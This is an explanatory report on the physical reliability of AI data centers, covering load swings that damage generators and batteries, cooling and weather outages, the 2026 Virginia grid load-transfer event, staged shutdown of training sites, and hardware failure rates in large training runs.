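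*DC-TORQ* argues that interaction factors of this kind are useful for screening, but that a full assessment also has to account for how the response varies with frequency. Both papers analyze the risk with models, so they do not show how often AI loads have damaged real generators. Their reasoning suggests that on-site generation is especially exposed, because a small plant that supplies a data center by itself has to absorb the whole of each swing in load, which many generators would share on a large grid.

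*AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in August 2026, reported actual damage, based on interviews with more than three dozen people who work in or around the power industry. Several said that cranks had broken off small gas engines at data centers. One said that gas turbines had cracked at Colossus, AI company xAI's computing site in Memphis, Tennessee, and that batteries there now smooth the load. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. Andrew Cunningham, head of the hydrogen company GeoPura, said turbines had also cracked at much smaller data centers in the United Kingdom.

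The batteries that smooth the load can wear out quickly too. Uptime Institute and others told Malik that operators had sometimes replaced them within months or even weeks. A swing every five seconds would put a battery through more than 17,000 small cycles a day. Each cycle causes much less wear than a full discharge, but conventional UPS batteries sit idle most of the time and weren't designed for continuous use.

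The evidence is strongest for batteries and generators. Malik also lists cooling systems among the equipment that malfunctions or wears out early, but gives no specific case. The claim about Colossus comes from one unnamed person, and some of the named sources have a commercial interest in the problem because they sell products that smooth power demand. Uptime Institute advises operators and has less obvious reason to exaggerate. Almost everyone Malik interviewed said the physical stress was evident, but their accounts do not show what share of sites has been damaged.

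Operators can reduce the swings without adding equipment by having the chips do useless calculations during pauses, though this wastes electricity. Others are changing their designs. Joulent is developing a 2.67-gigawatt campus in West Texas with the oil company Chevron. It added engineering time to meet Microsoft's requirement of 99.999% reliability, and will now start delivering power in 2028 instead of 2027.

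That standard allows about five minutes of downtime a year. A person involved in financing data centers told Malik that some sites are running only about 80% of the time, or about 73 days of downtime a year. This is one anonymous estimate, and Malik does not say how much of the lost time comes from damaged equipment. If it is roughly right, some AI sites stop far more often than surveys of ordinary data centers suggest.

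## How do weather and cooling failures shut down AI hardware?

In early 2026, winter weather took buildings at OpenAI's Abilene site offline for days. People familiar with the incident told Bloomberg it had affected some of the liquid-cooling machinery. The story, carried by Insurance Journal (2026), also says that reliability problems at the site had strained relations between Oracle, which owns the chips, and Crusoe, which built the campus. Both companies said their relationship remained strong.

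This is the closest known case to an accidental shutdown of a frontier training run, but few details are public. The newsletter Powerstack dates the outage to January. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* says "several" buildings were affected, which is probably too high. According to Epoch AI, only two buildings were operating by mid-January, and the third was about three months from completion. If Bloomberg's sources meant working buildings, both went offline and the site lost all the computing capacity it had at the time, 206 MW of IT power and about 255,000 H100-equivalents.

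Nobody has publicly identified the part that failed, the exact dates or the effect on training. Tom's Hardware reported that the two buildings handled training and inference (running finished models for users). Any training job there would have stopped when the chips lost cooling, but OpenAI has not said whether a major run was under way or whether it moved the work elsewhere. Oracle called the March coverage of Abilene "false and incorrect", but its replies addressed the site's expansion and schedule, not the outage.

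Cold weather can make computers overheat by disabling their cooling. The chillers stand outdoors, and water in exposed pipes can freeze if it stops moving. Water expands by about 9% when it freezes, enough to split a pipe. Ice can also jam valves or block sensors, and some chillers shut off in extreme cold because their refrigerant pressure falls too low. A burst pipe could explain an outage lasting days, since staff would have to repair, refill and test the loop before restarting the servers. There is no public evidence that this happened at Abilene.

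### Why dense racks have little time

If nothing removes the heat from a cooling loop, the time until the liquid gets too hot is

*t* = *mc*Δ*T*/*P*,

where *m* is the mass of the liquid, *c* is its specific heat (the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree), Δ*T* is the temperature rise the equipment can tolerate, and *P* is the heat that the chips produce per second. For water, *c* is about 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree.

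A rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips, the type in use at Abilene, produces roughly 130 kilowatts of heat. If its cooling loop holds 100 kg of water (an assumed figure, as real loops vary) and that water can warm by 20°C, it can absorb the rack's heat for 100 × 4,186 × 20 / 130,000 ≈ 64 seconds. For a Vera Rubin rack, which produces 190 to 230 kilowatts, the same water would last 36 to 44 seconds.

This calculation also assumes that the pumps keep running, so that the heat spreads through all the water. If the pumps stop, each chip heats mainly the liquid in its own cold plate. A chip that produces 1,000 watts would warm 100 grams of water by 20°C in about eight seconds. The metal of the cold plate would also absorb some heat, but this would add only a few seconds.

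What matters is the amount of water per kilowatt of heat, which differs enormously between these situations:

| What has failed | Water available per kilowatt | Time to warm by 20°C |
|---|---|---|
| The chillers of a whole building at Abilene, with the pumps still running | 37 kg | 51 minutes |
| Heat removal from one rack's loop, with the pumps still running | 0.77 kg | 64 seconds |
| The flow of coolant through one chip's cold plate | 0.1 kg | 8 seconds |

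The first row uses Crusoe's figure for the initial fill and again assumes even mixing. The other two rows use the amounts of water assumed above.

Most published cooling failures unfolded far more slowly than the lower two rows suggest. According to Google Cloud's timeline of its July 2026 outage in the Netherlands, the first storage systems shut themselves down 68 minutes after the water pumps stopped. At a Microsoft data center in Sydney in 2023, the main shutdown came nearly three hours after the first fault. Both sites ran ordinary cloud services, and staff had time to attempt repairs. At a dense AI cluster without backup power for its pumps, the chips would reach their temperature limits before anyone could walk to the equipment.

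### How chips protect themselves

A modern processor measures its temperature and throttles, or slows down, when it gets too hot. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to *fV*², where *f* is the clock frequency (how many cycles it completes per second) and *V* is the voltage. A lower frequency allows a lower voltage, so power falls faster than speed. If voltage fell in proportion to frequency, a chip running at 80% of its normal speed would use 0.8³, or about 51%, of its normal power. The real saving is smaller because the voltage can't fall below a certain level and part of the chip's power use doesn't depend on its speed.

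Throttling can keep a chip running when cooling is weak, but it only delays overheating when cooling has stopped. Halving the power of the rack in the example above would extend its 64 seconds to about two minutes.

If the temperature keeps rising, the chip or the server switches itself off. On many processors, the final cutoff is a hardware circuit that works even if the operating system has crashed. Servers, storage systems and network switches have their own temperature limits, so different parts of a cluster can shut down at different times.

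A training run is more sensitive to cooling failures than most work, because its chips have to wait for one another. Losing one rack normally stops the job until software or staff can restart it without that rack, so a run can stop while most of its chips are still cool.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, described this kind of self-protection after a data center in northern Virginia overheated on May 7, 2026. "Servers automatically shut down when the temperatures exceeded the operating thresholds", AWS wrote in a status update reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The problems began at 4:20 p.m. Pacific time, and AWS took 21 and a half hours to restore cooling capacity to its earlier level. Staff restarted the racks in phases as more cooling became available, because each rack adds heat as soon as it starts.

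The failure halted trading at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for almost seven hours, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Resumes Trading After Seven-Hour Exchange Outage* (2026). CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’* lists the gambling company FanDuel among the other customers affected. AWS did not explain in its updates why the cooling failed. It also mentioned a "loss of power" during the overheating without making clear whether this meant more than servers switching themselves off.

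Microsoft has reported similar automatic shutdowns. In September 2020, several chilled-water pumps stopped at one of its data centers in southern England, and automated systems began shutting down network, computing and storage equipment as temperatures rose. Data Center Dynamics reported that the site was unavailable for almost 11 hours. In November 2025, all the cooling units at a Microsoft site in its West Europe region went offline after a voltage drop. The heat then triggered what Microsoft, quoted by W.Media, called the servers' "built-in safety mechanisms".

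Automatic protection does not always cover everything. In the Dutch outage, engineers took 55 minutes to switch off all the remaining servers and network devices they could reach. Google Cloud said afterwards it would improve the automatic shutdown of its VMware service for cases where temperatures rise quickly.

A protective shutdown does not always prevent damage. In the Sydney failure, heat destroyed components in some storage equipment, according to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*. So many storage machines were damaged or switched off that some data and all its replicas became unavailable. A similar failure at an AI site could delay a training run's restart if the checkpoints were on the affected equipment.

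### A mistake before freezing weather

In November 2025, a cooling failure at CyrusOne's data center in Aurora, Illinois, halted CME's markets. The failure began with preparations for cold weather. The data center uses cooling towers, which release heat to the outdoor air, mostly by evaporating water. Operators have to protect the towers from ice, which can include draining them, but a drained tower removes much less heat.

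On the day before Thanksgiving, staff and contractors switched the cooling towers to a cold-weather mode without following the protocol. Temperatures then proved too high for the cooling system to cope in that mode, and the first attempts to fix the problem made it worse. This account comes from a confidential report that Bloomberg reviewed (Carrier Management, 2025). CyrusOne likewise said that workers had failed to follow standard procedures for draining the towers (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025).

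de Wet (2025), in *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market*, describes the site's cooling as N+2, with two spare units. The spare units would have been of little use if staff had put them into the same wrong mode as the others.

Industry executives told Bloomberg that automatic temperature controls could have overridden the mistake, but the building was about 20 years old and some of its critical functions were not automated. Bipasha Dey of Reuters reported that CyrusOne responded by installing more backup cooling. The extra cooling should help if another unit breaks, but it would not by itself prevent another procedural error.

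CME had a second data center near New York but chose not to start the complex process of moving its operations there. The market outage lasted more than ten hours because of that choice and the time needed to restore cooling.

### A lightning strike and a race to the roof

On August 30, 2023, lightning struck electrical infrastructure 18 miles from a Microsoft data center in Sydney. The voltage dipped, and chillers across several buildings shut down. Some restarted automatically, but technicians had to restart 13 by hand on the roofs, one building after another, according to Microsoft's review, quoted by Data Center Dynamics.

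Meanwhile, the servers kept running and the water in the cooling loops got warmer. By the time the technicians reached the last five chillers, the water was too hot to restart them. The chillers still worked, but a safety mechanism blocked the restart because water that warm can damage a chiller.

The five locked-out chillers served two data halls, which had seven chillers in total, including two on standby. The halls needed at least four to stay cool, but at most two could still run.

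| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:41 | Voltage drops and chillers shut down |
| 11:34 | Staff begin to shut down the remaining equipment in the two halls remotely |
| 12:12 | The chillers are running again |
| 13:30 | Temperatures return to normal |
| 15:10 | All equipment has power |
| 22:40 | Most services have recovered |

After the shutdown at 11:34, the servers stopped producing heat and the water cooled enough for the chillers to restart, which took only 38 minutes. Microsoft's preliminary review described the shutdown as "by design, to protect data durability and infrastructure health", according to Information Age. Some services that depended on the damaged storage and on databases did not recover fully until September 3.

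Microsoft concluded that the three technicians on site who could reset the chillers would have been enough if they had gone first to the buildings with the most heat to remove. Early reports had blamed a shortage of staff, after Microsoft's preliminary review said that only three people were on site, too few to restart the chillers in time. The company later clarified that other employees were also present but could not reset the chillers. It temporarily raised the night team from three to seven and fixed the software that should have restarted the chillers automatically.

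John Booth, a data center consultant, saw a more basic design flaw. He argued that the voltage dip should have triggered backup power for the cooling system as well as the computers. The better restart order would have helped the technicians get the chillers running before the water became too warm, but Booth's change could have removed the need to hurry. Ron Davis of Uptime Institute told Data Center Dynamics that he had been involved in a similar incident, in which the water quickly became too warm for the chillers to start.

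Booth's point applies even more strongly to AI sites. The technicians in Sydney had almost three hours and still ran out of time. A restart procedure that depends on people climbing to a roof would be too slow for a rack with about a minute of cooling left.

### Failures of the cooling controls

A small electronic controller can stop cooling equipment that has no mechanical fault. In the Dutch outage, the chillers had power throughout but shut down because their disabled controller could not restart the pumps, so no water flowed through them. Staff restored the flow by switching the pumps to manual control. Cooling fully recovered four hours and 41 minutes after the initial fault. The operator then installed a portable UPS for the chiller controllers, which need very little power.

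Software can cause the same problem without any disturbance on the grid. In 2019, a bug in third-party cooling software at an AWS data center in Tokyo caused excessive communication between the control system and the equipment, and the control system went offline. According to The Stack, the cooling equipment should then have run at full capacity by default, but the region still suffered a severe outage.

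### Heat waves

On July 19, 2022, during a record heat wave in Britain, several redundant cooling systems failed at the same time in one of Google's London data centers. In its incident report, Google also blamed "extraordinarily high outside temperatures". Engineers tried during the day to restore the cooling. At 6 p.m., with the temperature still above 35°C, they decided to power down the affected part of the site to prevent damage and a wider outage, according to ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures*.

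Hot weather weakens chillers because they must release heat into air that is already warm. The heat flowing from a chiller's outdoor coil is roughly proportional to the temperature difference between the refrigerant inside and the air outside. If the refrigerant is at 55°C, the difference is 30 degrees on a 25°C day but only 15 degrees on a 40°C day, so the coil releases about half as much heat. The chiller can compensate by compressing the refrigerant to a higher temperature, but this takes more electricity and raises the pressure. If the pressure gets too high, the chiller shuts itself off to avoid damage.

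Spare chillers offer less protection than usual during a heat wave, because the heat reduces the capacity of every unit on the roof at once, whereas a mechanical defect normally affects only one. Suppose a site normally needs four chillers and keeps a fifth as a spare. If each loses a quarter of its capacity, the five together provide only as much cooling as 3.75 normally would, so the site is short of cooling even though nothing has broken.

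Heat also disables cooling at smaller sites. In June 2026, again in record heat, chillers failed at the data center of Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth, England. The hospital declared a critical incident and postponed some planned appointments and procedures, according to ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026).

### Floods

Flooding can stop a data center without reaching the building. *This summer’s heat is a live stress test for data centers* (Bove, 2026) reports that historic floods in Texas in 2025 forced data centers onto backup diesel generators and cut off repair crews. It does not report that any of these sites lost their computers.

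One flood can defeat several protections that operators might treat as independent. It can damage the grid, delay repair crews and close the roads that fuel trucks use. If the grid stays down and the roads stay closed for 24 hours, a site with 12 hours of diesel will run out of power even if every generator works.

Serious flooding inside the building could keep a cluster offline for much longer than the cooling failures described above. An overheated server can usually restart once cooling returns, because it shuts itself down before the heat damages it. A flooded switchboard has no equivalent protection, and staff may have to clean, test or replace equipment before they can safely restore power.

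### How much heat threatens current sites

Several recent studies suggest that weather threatens most of the world's data centers, though none estimates how often the computers would stop. Bove reports that the climate analytics firm First Street found high risks from weather and climate, including flash floods and heat waves, for 79% of global data center capacity. *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard* (Hale, 2026) gives a lower figure, more than half of global capacity, for a narrower set of risks: rising temperatures, heat waves, drought and water stress.

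These figures measure exposure, so they count a data center in a hot region even if its designers gave it enough cooling for the local climate. London's climate is much milder than that of Texas, but the 2022 heat wave caused an outage in London, apparently because temperatures far exceeded what the site could handle. How unusual the weather is for a location may matter more than how hot the location normally gets.

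The news organization Rest of World found that almost 7,000 of the 8,808 data centers operating in late 2025 were in places with typical temperatures outside the optimal range for servers. This count is even harder to interpret because some of those places may be too cold rather than too hot. Cool air generally makes it easier to remove heat, so including such places would overstate the danger from heat.

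Drought is also a risk, mainly for sites that evaporate water. The Guardian found that 517 of 809 planned American data centers, or 64%, were in areas that had been under drought warnings in the past year.

Insurance data come closer to measuring actual harm. Zurich, a Swiss insurer, said in June 2026 that severe weather had become the leading cause of loss in its American data center business. But financial losses don't measure outages, because a storm that damages an expensive roof can cost more than a cooling failure that stops every computer for a day. Researchers at the World Economic Forum estimated in 2025 that extreme weather could cost data centers $3.3 trillion by 2055. That estimate combines damage with lost productivity and higher operating costs, so it can't be converted into a number of outages either.

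Liquid cooling should reduce part of the risk that hot weather poses to AI sites. Liquid carries heat away from a chip more effectively than air does, so the coolant can be warmer and still keep the chip within its temperature limits. Warmer coolant can release its heat outdoors even on a hot day, with less help from chillers. The benefit depends on how much of the server still needs fans to cool it.

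Heat can also cut off the electricity that cooling equipment needs. During a heat wave in 2026, temperatures of 44.3°C forced nuclear plants in France to shut down, according to Bove. In the United States, unusually hot weather in May led PJM, which operates the grid serving northern Virginia, to obtain emergency permission to curtail power to data centers. Such weather can leave a data center relying on its generators when its chillers need the most power.

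## What happens when a grid fault hits gigawatts of data centers at once?

On July 22, 2026, a fault on one power line in northern Virginia led dozens of data centers to switch from the grid to their own backup power within about 90 seconds. PJM, the regional grid operator, lost about 3,800 MW of demand, roughly three times what the full Abilene campus would draw. Engineers call this kind of switch a load transfer. The data centers keep running, but demand on the grid suddenly drops.

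### The morning of July 22, 2026

*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) combines PJM's account with preliminary findings from Dominion Energy, the local utility. Just outside a substation, a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line pulled free from the metal sleeve that held it. Dominion suspects that the sleeve had overheated because its bolts were badly tightened.

Circuit breakers disconnected the line in two to three cycles of the alternating current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds. Automatic equipment then switched the line back on, as it does after temporary faults such as those caused by lightning or squirrels. But this fault was permanent, so each reconnection caused another short circuit and another dip in voltage.

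| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The line faults; the breakers open, reclose at once and open again |
| 7:56:25 and 7:56:30 | The breakers at each end reclose in turn and open again |
| 7:56:33 | First wave: 2,970 MW of load leaves the grid |
| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | The breakers make their last attempts and lock open |
| 7:57:40 | Second wave: 1,099 MW leaves |
| 7:59:05 and 7:59:55 | Two reactors switch on to lower the voltage |
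| 8:06 | PJM's power imbalance is back within its limit |

PJM says the first wave of data centers to disconnect caused the second by raising the voltage, which led others to disconnect. The second wave came ten seconds after the last attempt to reclose the line, so the final voltage dips may also have contributed.

The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz (Hz), reached 60.092 Hz. PJM told power plants to produce less and brought the imbalance within its limit in nine minutes; the reliability standard allows 30. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour. Ting Labs, which monitors the grid through sensors in homes, detected voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago. Its chief executive told McLaughlin of Reuters that customers in northern Virginia had reported flickering lights and odd noises from their refrigerators.

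Accounts differ on how dangerous this was. In August, PJM said the grid had not experienced "significant reliability impacts". In November, PJM (2026) asked federal regulators to approve rules that would keep large computing sites connected during such faults, and wrote that the transfers had "posed serious threats" to reliability and safety. Uptime Institute's *Near miss highlights need for new grid codes* (2026) takes a similar view. Both positions can be right, since an event that operators handle well could still have been dangerous if it had been larger.

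### How much load left

The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but other measurements give smaller totals. Demand in Dominion's zone fell from 17,448 to 13,579 MW, a drop of 3,869 MW, or 22%. Demand across PJM fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a drop of 3,779 MW. Ordinary changes in other customers' demand, or data centers returning between the waves, could explain differences this small.

Some sources, including Ting Labs and Henry's *Large Load Risk*, give a total of about 3,000 MW, possibly because their figure covers only the first wave. PJM's rounded figure of 3,800 MW is the best supported.

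Many data centers stayed connected. The two main data center clusters in northern Virginia have peak loads of 4,248 and 2,186 MW, though they may not peak at the same time. The load that disconnected was about 60% of their combined peaks.

### The control scheme that counts voltage dips

A smaller event in the same area on July 10, 2024 shows why a brief fault can keep data centers off the grid for hours. The best account is *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid.

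At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The reclosing equipment caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds. In the affected area, the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. About 1,500 MW of load left the grid, all of it from data centers. The data centers' own controls disconnected it, rather than the utility's equipment.

NERC spoke to the owners and found three main ways in which their equipment responded:

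- A battery UPS takes over during a dip and returns the load to the grid soon after the voltage recovers.
- A diesel rotary UPS, of the kind Google uses in the Netherlands, starts its engine and usually keeps the load until someone transfers it back by hand.
- Some sites count the dips. After a set number within a set time, typically three in a minute, the site switches to backup and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand.

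The counting scheme makes sense for a single data center, because several dips in quick succession suggest that the grid is in trouble, and each one draws on the UPS batteries again. But a line that recloses onto a permanent fault produces the same pattern even when the rest of the grid is healthy. In 2024, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at that moment and did not return for hours.

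Shalin Savalia, an engineer who works on data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, calls this a failure to coordinate two protection schemes. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, he argues that the industry copied the same designs from campus to campus, so many sites respond to a disturbance in the same way. Backup equipment that works identically at dozens of sites can therefore become a problem for the grid, whereas independent equipment failures at each site remain local problems.

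The counting scheme may have contributed in 2026 as well. Dominion's log implies six dips in about 81 seconds, at nearly the same intervals as in 2024, and the first wave came eight seconds after the third dip. But Wharton attributes the transfer only to "voltage ride-through performance", meaning how well the sites stay connected during a disturbance, and does not identify the controls responsible. The load also returned much faster than in 2024.

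Several other events of this kind have occurred. On February 17, 2025, about 1,500 MW of demand left the grid in Dominion's zone. The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) reports that roughly 40 data centers were involved. According to a presentation hosted by CIGRE USNC (2025), the American branch of an association of power engineers, the Texas grid had also lost about 1,500 MW in one event by May 2025. Ireland had experienced three smaller events by then, the largest of 321 MW.

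### Why losing demand raises frequency

Power plants have to produce as much electricity as customers use from moment to moment. When demand suddenly drops, the steam, gas or water driving the turbines keeps pushing as hard as before, but the generators resist the turning less. The surplus energy makes the rotors spin faster, and because their speed sets the grid's frequency, the frequency rises.

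The initial rate of increase is

d*f*/d*t* = *f*₀Δ*P*/(2*E*),

where *f*₀ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the lost demand and *E* is the energy stored in all the spinning rotors. Suppose the rotors on a very large grid store 2,000 gigawatt-seconds of energy. A sudden loss of 3 gigawatts (GW) would then raise the frequency by 60 × 3 / 4,000 = 0.045 Hz per second. On a grid with a tenth as much stored energy, it would rise ten times as fast.

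Within seconds, controls called governors reduce the flow of steam, gas or water to the turbines, and the frequency stops rising. Grid operators then lower the plants' output further to bring the frequency back to 60 Hz.

The disturbance on July 22 was small partly because PJM belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, a synchronized grid that covers most of the eastern half of North America. In the 30 seconds up to 7:56:45, the power flowing from PJM to its neighbors rose from 2,119 to 5,304 MW, so generators far from Virginia absorbed much of the surplus.

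### Why it also raises voltage

Voltage depends more on local conditions. Transmission lines and transformers absorb reactive power in proportion to the square of the current. Reactive power is energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work, but it affects the voltage. If the current in a line falls by 22%, as total demand did in Dominion's zone, the line absorbs 39% less reactive power, because 0.78² is about 0.61.

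Utilities install capacitor banks to supply reactive power and keep the voltage up when demand is high. If the demand disappears, the banks keep supplying reactive power, and the voltage rises too far. In 2024, it reached 107% of normal before operators took some banks out of service. In 2026, some banks disconnected automatically, and the two reactors absorbed more of the surplus reactive power.

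High voltage can damage equipment and can also lead more data centers to disconnect, which raises the voltage further. In Virginia, the second wave of disconnections was 37% as large as the first. The process stopped there, in part because the utility lowered the voltage quickly. It might not stop so soon after a larger initial loss or in an area with less equipment to control the voltage.

### How much does frequency rise per gigawatt?

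Wharton's chart marks only the peak frequency, but Ting Labs' sensors measured close to 60 Hz immediately before the fault, so the frequency rose by about 0.092 Hz. Dividing that by the 3.8 GW of load that disconnected gives a rough estimate of 0.024 Hz per gigawatt.

The true figure could be higher, because the sources disagree about how much load had dropped off the grid when the frequency peaked. According to PJM, the peak came at 7:56, and nearly 3,800 MW had dropped off by 7:56:45. According to Dominion's log, the second wave dropped off almost a minute later. If Dominion's times are right, only the first 2,970 MW contributed to the peak, and the estimate becomes 0.031 Hz per gigawatt. If the frequency in the 2024 event also started at 60 Hz, it rose 0.047 Hz for a loss of 1.5 GW, which gives the same estimate.

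A small error in the starting frequency would also change the estimates. If the starting frequency was 59.99 Hz, the rise was 0.102 Hz, which makes either estimate about 11% higher.

PJM serves around 10 GW of large computing loads. A straight-line extrapolation suggests that if all of them disconnected at once, the grid's frequency would rise by 0.24 to 0.31 Hz, to about 60.3 Hz. This looks safe, because the rules described in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) would require large computing sites to keep running normally at up to 61.2 Hz.

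But the extrapolation assumes that the grid would respond to 10 GW as it did to 3.8 GW, only on a larger scale. There are several reasons to doubt this.

First, Savalia points out that generators already running at their minimum cannot reduce their output further. The first few gigawatts of surplus might use up the easiest reductions, after which each further gigawatt would raise the frequency more than the earlier ones. This danger is greater at night or in mild weather, when demand is low and many plants are already near their minimum.

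Second, generators have protective equipment that disconnects them if the frequency gets too high. Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads*, warn that this could turn a surplus of power into a shortage. Suppose a grid loses 10 GW of demand and the rising frequency then disconnects 15 GW of generation. The grid would be 5 GW short, and the frequency would start to fall. The falling frequency could then disconnect more equipment, as happened in Sri Lanka in 2025.

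Third, voltage could cause trouble well before frequency did. The frequency calculation doesn't account for where demand is lost, but losing 10 GW of demand in northern Virginia would affect voltage much more than losing 10 GW spread across PJM's whole territory. A large drop in demand also changes how power flows through the network, which can overload some lines or make it harder for generators to stay synchronized.

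The estimate also applies only to the Eastern Interconnection. Texas has a separate and much smaller grid, so each gigawatt of lost demand would raise its frequency more.

### Leaving the grid is not the same as stopping

In July 2026, dozens of data centers disconnected from the grid in less than two minutes. They switched to their own generators, according to PJM (2026), and as far as anyone has reported, their computers kept working, so the event does not appear to have demonstrated a mass shutdown. Savalia describes the typical transfer, seen from inside the facility, as "a clean success" in which computing continues without interruption.

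The evidence that the computers kept running is mostly indirect. PJM measures how much power the sites take from the grid, and that drops whether a data center's backup works or fails. If 50 sites switched to backup and each had a one-in-100 chance of failure, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one lost power. Failures at many of the sites, however, would have disrupted online services widely enough to be hard to miss.

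This limits what cutting off a cluster's grid supply could achieve. At a site with working generators, a training run could continue for as long as the fuel lasted. Most of the data center load that disconnected in 2024 stayed off the grid for hours, and the computers apparently kept running. To halt a run at such a site, the operator would also have to shut down the backup power or stop the computers directly.

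At the AI sites built with little backup, by contrast, a training run would stop once any batteries ran out. The Virginia events are therefore better evidence about the cloud data centers that dominate the area than about AI training sites in general.

### Why a staged power-down is safer

Shutting down a data center affects the grid in much the same way as a load transfer, since both remove demand. If operators switched off many large sites in the same minute, frequency and voltage could rise as much as they did in Virginia, or more.

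Stopping the training software would not avoid the problem, because power draw falls steeply when training pauses. If it fell by as much as Mughees and colleagues report, stopping the job at a 1.2 GW campus could remove about 0.9 GW of demand within seconds, even if no one cut the power.

Grids cope much better with gradual changes. PJM's demand reached a record 168,158 MW on July 2, 2026, according to EUCI's *Facing Economic, Capacity and Regulatory Pressures, PJM Offers New Policies*. That was 68,000 MW more than on the morning of the Virginia fault, a difference 18 times the size of the load transfer. The grid handled both levels of demand because operators could forecast the changes and adjust power plants over hours.

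A staged power-down uses the same principle. Suppose operators shut down 4 GW of data centers in 20 steps of 200 MW, one minute apart. Each step would raise the frequency by only about 0.005 to 0.006 Hz, and power plants could reduce their output before the next step. The utility could also disconnect capacitor banks as demand fell, so the voltage would stay close to normal.

This pace seems realistic. On July 22, PJM and its neighbors took nine minutes to deal with a surprise loss of about 3,800 MW, a rate of roughly 420 MW per minute. The planned shutdown would be less than half as fast, and operators would know about it in advance. The comparison is imperfect because PJM only had to bring the imbalance within a permitted limit, which is easier than removing it. The right pace would also depend on the local network and which power plants were running.

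Grid operators already plan for a similar maneuver. ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability organization, describes a PJM emergency procedure under which large customers would have to be ready to switch to their backup generators within 15 minutes. PJM warned of this on July 2 but did not need to go further.

Shutting down sites in stages need not delay an urgent shutdown by much. If one training run is dangerous, operators can stop the site running it first and shut down any others more slowly. The full Abilene campus would use about 1.2 GW, less than the sudden losses of about 1.5 GW that both the Eastern Interconnection and the much smaller Texas grid have withstood. Shutting down a site that size immediately would still seriously disturb the grid, and warning the grid operator would help. But the risk to the grid is mainly a reason to be careful about switching off many sites at once.

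The data centers would also have to return gradually. If several gigawatts of demand came back at once, power plants would be producing too little and the grid's frequency would fall. A large enough drop would trigger automatic load shedding, as in Sri Lanka. NERC reports no significant problems when the data centers reconnected in 2024, but it advises utilities to agree in advance with large customers on how quickly their load can return.

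## Why do training runs survive constant hardware failures?

Problems with chips, cables and software stop large training runs far more often than failures of the building's power or cooling. These interruptions can happen several times an hour on the biggest clusters, so developers have automated the recovery. The same recovery process also works after most power cuts.

### How one chip stops thousands

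A frontier model is too large for the memory of one chip, so developers spread its weights over many. They also run several copies of the model side by side, each on different data. At the end of every step, the copies exchange and average their gradients, which are the calculated adjustments to the weights. Every copy applies the same average, so they stay identical. Engineers call this synchronous training.

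When a chip fails, its copy of the model cannot finish the step, and the other copies cannot complete the average. They could in principle leave the broken copy out, but standard communication software fixes the list of participants when the job starts, so changing the list means restarting every chip. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a technical report on a 65-billion-parameter model, describes a cluster of just 480 chips where a single failed chip forced the whole job to restart and hardware problems came up almost every week.

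Some failures produce no error message. The healthy chips wait for data that never arrives, and Nvidia's communication software can take 30 or 60 minutes to time out, according to Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*. They counted about 55,000 incidents in three months of training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and about 10% were hangs of this kind.

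### More chips, more failures

Suppose each chip, together with its share of the servers and cables, fails at an average rate λ, and the failures are independent. A cluster of *N* chips then has *N*λ failures per unit of time, and the mean time between interruptions is

*M* = 1/(*N*λ).

Doubling the number of chips halves *M*, the mean time between failures. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) found that this held for jobs on more than 32 chips, using 11 months of data from two clusters at Meta. The larger cluster, which had eight chips in each server, had 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. A job on 16,384 chips uses 2,048 servers, so at that rate it would fail about 13 times a day, or once every 1.8 hours.

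The failure rate λ varies a lot, even within one company. Meta's second cluster had only 2.3 failures per 1,000 servers per day. On its first cluster, the monthly average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 as engineers fixed some problems and others appeared.

The best-known public record comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days on 16,384 chips. Of the interruptions, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, so an unexpected one came every 3.1 hours on average. Wan and colleagues cite a figure of 2.78 hours for hardware failures in this run, but that is the average for all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones.

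Faulty chips caused 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions, chip memory 72, software bugs 54, network switches and cables 35, and power supplies inside the servers three. The list includes no power cut to the building and no failure of its cooling plant. Hot weather slowed the chips by 1% to 2% around midday. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, and the run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

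Meta has since published figures for larger clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Llama 3's rate works out at 3.8, so the newer hardware or its management was more reliable. Cooling caused two of the newer job's 678 interruptions.

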